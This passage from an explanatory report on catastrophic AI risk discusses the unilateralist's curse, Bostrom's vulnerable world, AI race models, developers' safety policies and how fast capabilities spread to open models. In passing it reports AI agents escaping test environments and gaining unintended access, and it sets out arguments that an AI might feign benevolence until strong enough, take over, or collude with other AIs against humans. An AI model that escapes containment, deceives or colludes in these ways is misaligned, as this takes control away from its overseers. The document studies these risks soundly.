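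*AI Safety* (2024), a philosophical paper that likens AI development to a climb, calls this approach mitigation. It starts from the argument against safety measures that if a fall is inevitable, equipment that keeps the climber going only means a fall from higher up. One reply is to make the fall less damaging. That works for AI only if *q* can be kept low as systems become more capable, and no formula can show whether that is possible. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) also warns against combining misaligned systems, harmful users, careless organisations and competition in one universal equation, since they may have different causes and need different safeguards.

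### When well-meaning people misjudge

Well-meaning and careful people can still do harm. Suppose scientists in each of twenty countries can cool the Earth by releasing sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere. Nineteen governments conclude that this would do more harm than good. The twentieth disagrees and releases the particles, which cools the whole planet.

When any one member of a group can take an action that affects all of them, the one with the most favourable opinion of it decides whether it happens, and that opinion is the most likely to be an overestimate. Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg call this the unilateralist's curse. If each of five well-meaning actors has an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a harmful act to be good, the chance that at least one of them does it is 23 per cent, rising to 64 per cent with twenty actors.

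Publishing a model's weights is an act of this kind. If twenty companies hold equally dangerous models and one publishes its model because it wrongly thinks that is safe, the caution of the other nineteen no longer protects anyone. Turchin and colleagues also note that the curse may lead groups who believe safe AI is possible to do more than they should.

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg suggest three remedies. The actors can share their information and reasons before anyone acts, though this is difficult if the actors are rivals or the information is itself dangerous. Failing that, each can allow for the curse in its own reasoning, as a bidder at an auction might remember that the highest bidder has often overestimated the item's value. A government about to release the particles would ask why nineteen others had declined. Or the actors can agree to defer to the group, for example by following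 the majority even when they disagree with it. With five actors who each err 5 per cent of the time, the chance that a majority errs is about 0.1 per cent.

That last figure again assumes that errors are independent, but companies that rely on the same flawed test could all reach the same wrong conclusion. Giving every member a veto is no solution either, because it would block many good proposals. If each of twenty members has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly objecting, a good proposal fails 64 per cent of the time.

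Countries may also disagree because they want different things. Weitzman (2015) uses the term "free-driver" for cases such as geoengineering, where acting is so cheap that whoever wants the most of something can impose it on everyone else. Sharing information would not settle a dispute between a hot country and a cold one, so Weitzman looks for a voting rule instead. None of these remedies would restrain someone who wants to do harm.

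### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom considers what such people could do with a sufficiently destructive technology. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey, meaning mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons could have been one, but they need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to produce, and only nine states have nuclear weapons. Bostrom imagines a world in which anyone could make one from a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Governments there could not keep the method secret for long or confiscate all the glass, and many cities would be destroyed.

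Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, some set of capabilities will eventually make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". This condition has three features. States cannot watch people closely enough to prevent nearly every serious crime. The world cannot reliably solve global problems when vital national interests are at stake. People's motives also vary widely, so that many act largely out of self-interest and a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even if they suffered greatly for it. Devastation here means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's population, about 1.2 billion people today, or a drop in global output of more than half that lasts over a decade.

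Bostrom distinguishes four types of vulnerability:

- **Type 1, "easy nukes"**: individuals or small groups can easily cause mass destruction, and some of them want to.
- **Type 2a, "safe first strike"**: powerful actors can devastate civilisation and have an incentive to do it, such as the fear that an enemy will strike first.
- **Type 2b, "worse global warming"**: a great many people have an incentive to do slightly harmful things that add up to devastation.
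- **Type 0, "surprising strangelets"**: a technology has a hidden danger, so that people who have weighed the risks and agreed to use it destroy civilisation by accident.

The Castle Bravo bomb test of 1954 shows how a serious miscalculation might happen. American scientists expected the bomb to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would not contribute.

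AI could create any of these vulnerabilities. A single unsafe system matters most for the first, for example by teaching a novice to make a deadly germ. The more harm one success does, the less easy the task has to be to threaten civilisation. Bostrom thinks that if five semi-skilled people needed a year to build a small nuclear bomb, most cities would probably survive. If the same five people could use that year to make a germ that kills billions from a single release, he thinks civilisation would probably not last more than a few years.

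A rough calculation shows why the level of skill matters. Suppose one person in ten million, or about 800 people worldwide, would destroy civilisation if they could. If only one person in a thousand has the necessary skill, and skill is unrelated to motive, the expected number with both is below one. If an AI system gives the skill to one person in ten, the expected number is about 80.

Bostrom claims that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false, though he does not claim it is true. He lists four ways to protect a vulnerable world: restricting technology, changing the range of people's motives, extremely effective policing and effective global governance. He expects little of the first two. The policing would require watching everyone, everywhere, in real time. More limited measures could deal with particular dangers. For example, a few closely monitored companies could make DNA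 to order, so that people would not need to own the machines that make it. A company that keeps its model's weights on its own computers offers similar protection.

The economist Robin Hanson replied in the blog post *Vulnerable World Hypothesis*. Hanson doubts that small groups are becoming more destructive, because he has never seen a data series showing it for guns, bombs, poison, germs, planes, hacking or financial crashes. He quotes the writer Kevin Kelly, who claimed in 2012 that a person working alone could not kill more people than someone 2,000 years earlier. He also quotes Sandberg, who compared weapons by an index of killing power and found that nuclear bombs were about level with the AK-47 rifle per dollar. The heavier weapons also need large support teams. Sandberg found no strong trend in the damage that small actors do.

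This is good evidence against the claim that the world has been growing steadily more fragile. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, writes that deeper understanding gives people more and more power to both improve and damage the world, and Hanson could fairly ask for numbers to support that. The evidence against a future black ball is weaker, because a single invention could break the pattern. One reader of Hanson's post objected that thieves do not pay what a weapon cost to build. That applies even more to AI, since even the most expensive model costs almost nothing to copy.

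Hanson also objects on policy grounds that governments may respond badly to unlikely disasters, as he thinks they did when people worried about nanotechnology. Lawyers similarly say that extreme cases make bad law. In his paper, Bostrom looks for new benefits of stronger government but says almost nothing about its dangers. This is a serious gap, because a system able to watch everyone could itself do lasting harm in the wrong hands.

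### Normal technology or superintelligence

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller argument that the harm will stay limited. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed the world over decades while people remained in control. Researchers may invent a method quickly, but companies then have to turn it into products, and people and organisations have to change how they work. This last stage is slow, especially where mistakes are dangerous.

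Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish intelligence from power. A brilliant program cannot shut down a power station it has no access to, so its owners can limit the damage by restricting what it may do, monitoring it and keeping ways to stop it. These measures do not depend on the program being aligned. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that a model can reliably refuse to help with misuse, because harm often depends on context that the model lacks, such as whether a request for a polite email asking someone to open a document comes from a secretary or a fraudster. They would put more effort into defences at the point of attack, such as email filters and secure software, and they note that defenders can use AI too. They think confining AI to a few companies would make society more fragile by creating single points of failure.

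Narayanan and Kapoor later explained that "normal" did not mean trivial or predictable. In November 2025 they published a statement of common ground with the forecasters behind *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly takes over AI research and escapes human control. Both sides agreed that strong artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do almost anything a person can, would not be a normal technology if it arrived and came into use soon. So the claim that harms stay bounded depends partly on how soon such systems arrive and how quickly people give them power.

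Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue the opposite in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). They say that developers do not write a modern AI's goals into it, and that nobody can predict what goals training will lead it to pursue once it is much more capable. They think those goals will probably not include human survival. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, 2010) had already argued that mere indifference would endanger people, because an AI may have other uses for the resources they need. Such an AI might also pretend to be benevolent until it was strong enough not to need to. According to MIRI's *The Problem*, the institute's research scientists expect an unprecedented catastrophe if anyone develops smarter-than-human AI this decade.

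Critics object that the book's argument is about current training methods but uses little evidence from current models. The details of how an AI would win are also speculative. In a 2008 chapter, Yudkowsky imagines an AI that works out how proteins fold, orders some proteins by courier and has molecular machines within about a week. AI has since become very good at predicting protein structures and nothing similar has happened, though the scenario requires a much more capable system with its own reasons to act. Yudkowsky offered it only as an example, because he thought a superintelligence would come up with something better. Similarly, an amateur can be sure of losing to a chess champion without knowing the champion's moves in advance, but chess players start with equal pieces, while a new AI would start with few resources of its own in a world that people control.

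The AI agents that got out of test environments at Anthropic and OpenAI are evidence for both sides. They gained access that nobody had meant to give them, which counts against relying on restrictions. They also caused no catastrophe, as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect, but Yudkowsky and Soares would also expect none from systems well below superintelligence.

The two pairs of writers disagree on two facts, one of which is whether a single system can cause a catastrophe alone. Narayanan and Kapoor think it would run into too many obstacles, since it would need materials, access, time and people's cooperation. Yudkowsky and Soares think a superintelligence could obtain all of these. A single system might also not be acting alone, because the owner of enough chips can run a vast number of copies of one model that work together.

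The harm also depends on whether anyone else could stop the system. Narayanan and Kapoor expect defenders with similar AI, and institutions that learn from smaller incidents, to keep up. Yudkowsky has answered that several superintelligences might well hold each other in check, but could make agreements among themselves that leave humans out. In that case, having many AIs on the defending side would protect people only if some of them were reliably on people's side. Researchers can already measure how well defences work against weaker systems, but the results may be a poor guide to how well they would work against stronger ones.

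## Do careful developers stay careful when they have rivals?

Careful developers tend to take less care when they have close rivals, though how much less depends on the kind of competition. A company that spends two extra months on safety tests may lose customers and staff to one that doesn't. But a catastrophe would hurt all of them, so they also have a reason to hold back together. Since 2025 companies have loosened some of their safety promises, citing competition, but they have also accepted delays and outside inspection that no law required.

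### A race in which safety costs speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) describes the pressure with a small mathematical model in which *n* teams race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and μ with every value equally likely, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest score, *c* − *s*, wins. Its AI works well with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

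Suppose one team has a capability of 1.5 and a safety level of 0.9, so it scores 0.6. A less capable team, with a capability of 1.2 and a safety level of 0.4, scores 0.8 and wins. The chance of a disaster is 60 per cent, rather than the 10 per cent it would have been if the first team had won.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, the team doesn't mind who wins, and if *e* is 1, it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The larger μ is, the more skill matters compared with recklessness. Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a team's score, which is half the range of possible capabilities if μ is 2 but only a tenth of it if μ is 10.

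Armstrong and colleagues look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, all teams choose the same *s* and each wins with probability 1/*n*. Suppose one team then lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth *s* − *s*(1 − *e*) = *se*, so the expected gain is ε*se*/μ. The extra danger only matters to the team if it wins, so the expected cost is ε/*n*. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost, which gives

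*s* = μ / (*en*)

If μ is at least *en*, the teams take every precaution. Otherwise the chance of a disaster is 1 − μ/(*en*).

If each team knows its own capability *x* but not the others', its safety level in equilibrium is

*s* = *x* / (*en* − *e* + 1)

up to a maximum of 1. The most capable team always wins, but it takes fewer precautions the weaker it is.

If all capabilities are public, the outcome depends on the leader's advantage over the second team, Δ. The second team can overtake the leader only by setting its own safety just below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to it, and letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The two are equal when *s* = Δ/*e*, so this is the most safety the leader can choose, again up to 1, without giving the second team a reason to cut its precautions and win.

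Averaging over all possible capabilities gives the probability of a disaster. For μ = 2 and *e* = 1 it is:

| What the teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0 | 0.60 |
| Only their own | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Everyone's | 0.42 | 0.67 |

### More teams, more enmity, more information

A team in a crowded race will probably lose, and a losing team's own carelessness does it no harm. In the case without information, the harm to a team from cutting safety falls from ε/2 with two teams to ε/5 with five, while the gain for any given *s* stays the same. When capabilities are public, more teams also make the race closer. With *n* teams, the average gap between the top two is μ/(*n* + 1), which for μ = 2 falls from 0.67 with two teams to 0.33 with five.

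Enmity raises the risk because it makes losing worse. If *e* falls from 1 to 0.5, the risk with five teams falls from 60 to 20 per cent when nobody knows anything, and from 67 to about 45 per cent in the other two cases. Teams could lower the risk by agreeing beforehand to share the winnings. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) builds on the same model to study such a promise, under which a company would give away part of any extreme profits it made from AI.

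More surprisingly, it is dangerous for teams to know how capable they and their rivals are. A team that knows it is weak knows it can win only if all its rivals are weak too. In that case the race is close, and a small cut in safety improves its chances a lot. A leader who sees a rival just behind has a similar reason to cut safety. Teams without this knowledge can't react to either situation.

Adding teams can reduce the risk. When teams know only their own capability and μ is high, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is unlikely to beat many rivals. With *e* = 1, five teams are safer than two once μ is above about 7.3. At μ = 10, the risk is 1.3 per cent with two teams and 0.5 per cent with five. If the teams could see each other's capabilities, the risk would be about 10 per cent with two and 22 per cent with five. Armstrong and colleagues therefore recommend encouraging teams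 to merge and think splitting them up would help only in very specific situations.

### Several winners and time to react

Some of the model's assumptions fit today's industry badly. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all sell frontier models at the same time, so a developer that comes second still earns money, which should reduce the temptation to cut corners. But the model counts only disasters that the winner causes. If all five teams in the table's first row finished their AIs and used them with *s* = 0.4, and their failures were independent, the chance of at least one disaster would be 99 per cent instead of 60 per cent.

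Safety work does not always slow a developer down. Training a model to follow instructions makes it easier to control and also easier to sell, so a company would do it even with no concern about catastrophic risk. Safety and speed conflict over precautions that customers don't notice, such as two more months of testing for dangerous skills.

*To regulate or not* (2019) models a race of many steps instead of a single choice. Unsafe developers move faster and save the cost of precautions, but they may suffer a setback that wipes out their own gains. Such a setback is more like a failed product than a catastrophe, which would also hurt people outside the race.

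Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, ran a race of this kind with 338 people playing in pairs. In each round a player chose Safe, which moved them one step, or Unsafe, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more but increased their own risk of a setback. The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The data supported neither of the researchers' predictions, which were that a higher maximum would make people play more safely and that cautious people would choose Safe more often. People in the 60 and 90 per cent groups chose Unsafe about equally often.

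Fernández Domingos and Han also found that players were more likely to choose Unsafe if their opponent had just done so, and that players who were behind chose it more than those who were ahead. They had not planned these analyses in advance, and the effect of being ahead was statistically significant in one version but not in another, so someone should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on these findings. If the effect of being behind held up, it would be bad for safety, because every race has someone behind.

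In the newest game-theoretic models, a catastrophe harms every firm, and firms choose how fast to advance while safety research continues at a fixed rate. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) takes this approach with two equal players, as does *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), in which each firm may race, slow down or stop at any moment. Once the more advanced firm's capabilities exceed what safety research can handle, a disaster may end both firms' profits. Both firms race if this risk is low and hold back if it is high, without any government telling them to. At intermediate levels of risk, both outcomes are stable, and each firm does what it expects the other to do.

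The risk may have to be very high before firms hold back. Suppose both firms' profits would grow by 20 per cent a year if they raced, and by 10 per cent if they kept level with safety research. By Fudenberg and Koh's formula, both would do better by holding back only if racing carried a risk of disaster of at least about 10 per cent a year. Even then, a firm that expected its rival to race might race too. Most people outside the firms would presumably want them to slow down at a much lower risk, but the firms in the model count only their own lost profits.

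Fudenberg and Koh also reach the opposite conclusion from Armstrong and colleagues about information. They find that holding back is harder if a firm can hide its progress until release, because it can then build a long lead before its rival responds. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams choose only once, so they can use what they know about a rival to cut corners but not to respond when the rival speeds up. AI companies make such choices repeatedly, so Fudenberg and Koh's newer result is the better guide to whether they should let others see what they are building.

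*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model three companies during the period in which AI takes over AI research. When the companies race, this period lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent risk of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, it would last 69 months and carry a 4 per cent risk. Each company races partly because it bears only a share of the danger it adds, and partly because it wants to win the market. The wish to win the market accounts for about 65 per cent of the difference in risk, or 44 per cent if the risk at full speed is 25 per cent. If only one company slows to the pace of the common rule, its rivals slow down only part of the way, and the risk falls much less than it would if all three followed the rule.

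The 18 months and the 75 per cent come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, and are not findings. Gan chose the strength of competition so that the model would reproduce that speed. The benefit of delay also depends on safety research continuing to make later systems less dangerous. If it doesn't, going slowly could add risk, because people would live with dangerous systems for longer. The result about a single company's restraint seems more robust, since it depends only on rivals still wanting to win.

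### When cooperation pays

The philosopher Amanda Askell, with Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield, argued in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019) that rival developers will not necessarily undercut each other on safety. Suppose two companies earn 4 each if both are careful and 2 each if both rush. If only one rushes, the careful one earns 1. If the one that rushes earns 5, each company does better by rushing, whatever the other does. If it earns only 3, perhaps because an accident would turn customers against the whole industry, a company with a careful rival does better by being careful too.

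In the second case, trust between the companies matters more than a change in their goals. According to Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, cooperation is more likely if developers trust one another, have much to gain together and lose little when others fail to cooperate. It also helps if exploiting a careful rival brings little advantage and a race would hurt everyone. They suggest joint safety research and more openness to oversight, which would both let companies see whether their rivals are keeping their commitments. None of this helps with a developer that is indifferent to the danger, and one such developer may be enough to start the others racing.

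### Promises with a clause about rivals

Since April 2025, OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, has allowed the company to lower its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promises to first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It also promises to keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

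Two companies with this clause could not keep lowering their standards in response to each other, because each would have to stay more careful than the one it was reacting to. But the least careful developer could lead all the others to lower their standards to just above its own. The reasoning behind the clause also works better for some dangers than for others. A second model that helps with cyberattacks adds fairly little risk if anyone can already get the same help from the first, but a second system that might escape its developer's control is an additional risk.

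Anthropic went further in February 2026, when it dropped a pledge to pause development from the third version of its Responsible Scaling Policy. The original 2023 policy had committed the company to pause if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability, as GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* recounts. Anthropic's new *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead has regular risk reports, external review and an appendix on "commitments related to competitors".

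*Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge* (Shapero, 2026) quotes the company's argument that if one developer paused while others went on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". The company also said that careful developers would lose their ability to do safety research. An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

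Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word, and that some concluded no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. Anthropic's reasoning fits Gan's model, in which a lone company's restraint achieves little. But any developer that thinks it is more careful than its rivals can use the same argument, and probably most do think so. The pledge was also supposed to apply in exactly the situation where keeping it would be expensive.

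Other companies' policies promise so little that they would be hard to break. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest with 34 per cent, Cohere lowest with 8, and the median was 18. A company that matched the best of the twelve on every criterion would have scored 54, so companies could make up much of the shortfall with known methods.

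Most of the policies use phrases such as "may consider" or "as appropriate" for important steps like pausing development, and it is often unclear who would decide. Several measure risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let the whole industry's standards slip. Seven of the twelve scored zero for involving internal auditors. Some companies had weakened earlier commitments without clearly explaining why. The scores involve some judgement and measure what companies wrote down, so a company might be more or less careful than its policy requires. The scores also predate Anthropic's change of February 2026.

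### Commercial reasons for care

Companies also have selfish reasons to be careful, such as the fear of paying for the harm they cause. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is worth 0 even to the team that caused it. If that team also had to pay a penalty of 1, as much as it hoped to gain by winning, the safety level of five teams without information would rise from 0.4 to 0.9 (again for μ = 2 and *e* = 1), and the chance of a disaster would fall from 60 to 10 per cent.

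Real penalties are much smaller. Stelling and colleagues note that California's SB-53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer violates its own safety framework. By comparison, Anthropic raised $81 billion when it went public in November 2026. Courts also can't collect more than a company owns, and the worst catastrophes might leave no courts to sue in. Liability is therefore a better deterrent against ordinary accidents than against the disasters that matter most here.

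Customers also pay for reliability, but the market rewards safety mainly where a failure would hurt the buyer. A bank will not buy an agent that sometimes empties the wrong account. But the bank gains nothing if the same model refuses to help a stranger make a weapon, and the start-up Abliteration hopes some customers will pay extra for a model that never refuses.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, thinks this pressure goes further. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes a "Race to the Top" in which people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice and, at his request, tell the companies they turned down. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, "almost without fail". Amodei has an obvious interest in this account and gives no figures, but it is plausible for recruitment because good researchers are scarce and many worry about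 AI. In July 2026, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asks the American government to support an international effort to develop ways of slowing automated AI research. The statement also describes "intense competitive pressure" on each company not to slow down alone.

Rivals have also begun to check each other's work. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's public models and published the results. A competitor has good reason to look hard for faults. But such tests cover only models that are already on sale, so they don't reveal the progress a company keeps to itself, which is the subject of Fudenberg and Koh's result.

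Embedded evaluators could help developers stay careful when they have rivals. These are outside experts who work inside a company with much the same access as its employees. Amodei committed Anthropic to having them in September 2026, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Anthropic has since brought in six people from METR, a non-profit organisation that tests AI. Anthropic cannot veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. If every leading company did the same, each could slow down with less fear that a rival was secretly racing ahead.

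In the same September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up the development of its own successors. At the end of November Anthropic postponed the training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Amodei said no particular incident had prompted the delay, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The company had gone public eleven days earlier, so it risked disappointing new shareholders. Its shares were up about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the postponement, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026), though one morning's price is weak evidence of what a long delay would cost.

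Anthropic also promised that for 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it would not use that model to improve future ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving at 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and thinks Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85. Fourteen days does look like a delay that a company can risk on its own. Anthropic could probably risk a longer one than most companies, because it was ahead. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had pointed out in September that the company was winning the race it proposed to slow.

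A joint slowdown would achieve more but may be illegal. Within a week of the September essay, subscribers to ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google. They claim the companies agreed to slow down together and so reduced the value of what subscribers pay for. As evidence, they cite public replies supporting Amodei's proposals from Altman, SpaceXAI's chief executive Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's chair Demis Hassabis, all made on the day the essay appeared. The plaintiffs do not object to a company slowing down by itself (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). Amodei had foreseen the problem and asked the government to mediate talks between companies about slowing down, or at least to make them possible.

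## How fast do new AI capabilities reach other developers?

In 2026, open-weight models have mostly matched the abilities of the best closed models three to nine months after those models came out. This delay is usually called the capability lag, and the spread of abilities is called proliferation. If a careful company finds that its new model can break into computer networks, it can restrict access and warn others. But within months, another developer will probably offer the same ability without taking either precaution.

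### Routes from one developer to another

The easiest way to catch up is to read what others publish. In 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot published experiments with Attention Residuals, a method that lets each layer of a neural network draw on the outputs of selected earlier layers. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* reports that a model using one version of this method matched an ordinary model while needing 20 per cent less computing power for training. Any rival can now use the method to make the same saving. But American companies have become more secretive. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) notes that OpenAI published the architecture, data and algorithms of GPT-2 in 2019 but almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023.

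Unpublished methods still spread when staff change jobs, which Pilz and colleagues describe as the main way efficiency improvements now reach other developers. A contract can stop engineers from taking documents with them, but they will still remember which experiments failed. For example, Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines Lab in 2025 with several former colleagues. By July 2026 the company had released Inkling, an open-weight model with 975 billion weights (Dubach, 2026, *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*).

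Another route is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. A developer sends the stronger model many questions, keeps the good answers, and fine-tunes its own model to give similar ones. This works even on a closed model if the developer can buy access. Suppose the stronger model costs $25 per million tokens (a token is a short piece of text, often part of a word). A million answers of 2,000 tokens each would cost $50,000, while developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The developer still needs a decent model to start from, so distillation doesn't replace pre-training.

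DeepSeek openly used distillation in January 2025, when it taught smaller models from Alibaba and Meta to reason step by step using about 800,000 examples, most of them produced with its R1 model. Distilling a competitor's closed model is more contentious. An investigation by the US House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. The committee also calls for an American alternative to Chinese models, so it is not a neutral source. Outsiders can rarely tell how much a model owes to distillation because developers seldom publish their training data.

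Publishing a model's weights gives other developers all of its capabilities at once. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four key releases from February to August 2026, all from the Chinese companies Z.ai and Moonshot. Newer releases include Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro and Amazon's Ergo. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in late October, according to The Next Web (*Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026).

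A thief could get the same files for a closed model. At one byte per weight, a model the size of Inkling takes up just under a terabyte. That fits on a portable drive and takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second. Pilz and colleagues name competitors, states and major terrorist groups as possible thieves. No theft had been publicly confirmed as of December 2025, but that is weak evidence that none had happened, since a state that stole a model would have good reason to keep quiet.

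### The access effect and the performance effect

Even if nobody published, distilled or stole anything, others would catch up eventually, because it keeps getting cheaper to train a model to a given standard. Pilz and colleagues describe this with two functions. A developer invests *i* dollars, which buys an amount of compute *h*(*i*). Its algorithms, *a*, turn that compute into performance *p*, such as accuracy in predicting the next word of a text:

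*p* = *a*(*h*(*i*))

Better chips improve *h* and better methods improve *a*. The price performance of AI chips doubled about every two years between 2006 and 2021. Between 2012 and 2022, better algorithms halved the compute needed to reach a given accuracy in image recognition every nine months. Together, these trends cut the cost of reaching that accuracy by a factor of about 3.6 each year. At that rate, a model that cost $1,000 to train in 2017 would have cost about $6 in 2021. The actual cost of training one image classifier fell from just over $1,000 to $5 over that period.

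This has two effects. The *access effect* is that a given performance costs less, so more people can afford it. The *performance effect* is that a given sum buys better performance, so those who could already afford the best models can now go further. Suppose a new capability requires a training run that costs *L* dollars, and a smaller developer has only *F* dollars to spend. With costs falling 3.6-fold a year, the smaller developer has to wait

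ln(*L*/*F*) / ln 3.6

years. If *L* is $1 billion, a developer with $100 million waits about 1.8 years and one with $1 million about 5.4 years.

By the time a developer with $100 million can train a model that once cost $1 billion, a leader with $1 billion can train one that would once have cost $10 billion. Leaders also keep spending more, and Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the cost of training frontier models is rising 3.5-fold a year. If that growth and the gains in efficiency both continued, after two years the leader could train a model that would have cost more than $150 billion at the start.

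Most dangerous capabilities will therefore probably appear first in the models of the developers that spend the most. Suppose a model must reach a certain level of performance before it can find and exploit unknown flaws in software. The company that spends the most reaches that level first and is the only one with the capability until others reach it too. The leader may still have the best model then, but it can no longer control who can find those flaws. Pilz and colleagues conclude that overseeing the largest developers can address the most severe risks, "at least for a time", and that these developers should warn governments early about coming capabilities.

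There are exceptions. AlphaFold, a program that predicts the structure of proteins, needed about a thousandth of the training compute of GPT-3, so a small laboratory could be the first to build a dangerous biological tool. The leading developer may also not discover what its own model can do until after releasing it to the public. And on some tasks there is little or no room to improve. Programs have recognised over 99 per cent of handwritten digits since the early 2000s, so a better model gains almost nothing. Likewise, once a model can give a correct recipe for a poison, a more capable model cannot make the recipe more correct, so any developer that reaches that point is level with the leader on that task.

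### Measurements of the lag

In this model, every developer has to train its own systems. In practice, followers also use published methods and distillation and hire the leaders' former employees, and the measured lags are much shorter than 1.8 years.

The best-documented estimate, from Epoch AI, is that the best open-weight model was on average four months behind the best model of any kind between 1 January and 28 May 2026. The average gap was 8 points on an index that combines scores from many benchmarks, similar to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. To measure the lag, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model on each day and found the latest date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better. It recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the scores, and counted the open model as level if it beat the other model in at least 5 per cent of them. This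 rule favours open models, and the lag would be six months if they had to score strictly higher than the model they were catching up with.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why the true gap may be larger still. Companies don't always release their most capable models, and open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers work harder to improve scores on public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on LessWrong, compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models lagged by 8 to 10 months on private ones and 4 to 6 months on public ones. The American government's AI testing centre, CAISI (2026), found that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind in April 2026, twice Epoch AI's average for the same period.

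Results for GLM-5.2, which Z.ai released in June 2026, show how much the estimated lag depends on the test. Several testers looked for the closed model that GLM-5.2 most resembled. CAISI used its own set of evaluations. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested only cyber skills. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

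| Test of GLM-5.2 | Closed model it matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Cyber skills (CAISI) | Opus 4.6 | about 4 months |
| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Overall capability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | about 6 months |
| Long simulated attacks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

In the main simulation, a model attempts a 32-step attack on a company network of about 20 computers. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. The network has no active defenders, so a real one would be harder to break into. AISI also treats this result as weaker evidence than its result from short tasks, because it has fewer simulations and because a model may get stuck through poor planning rather than a lack of hacking skill.

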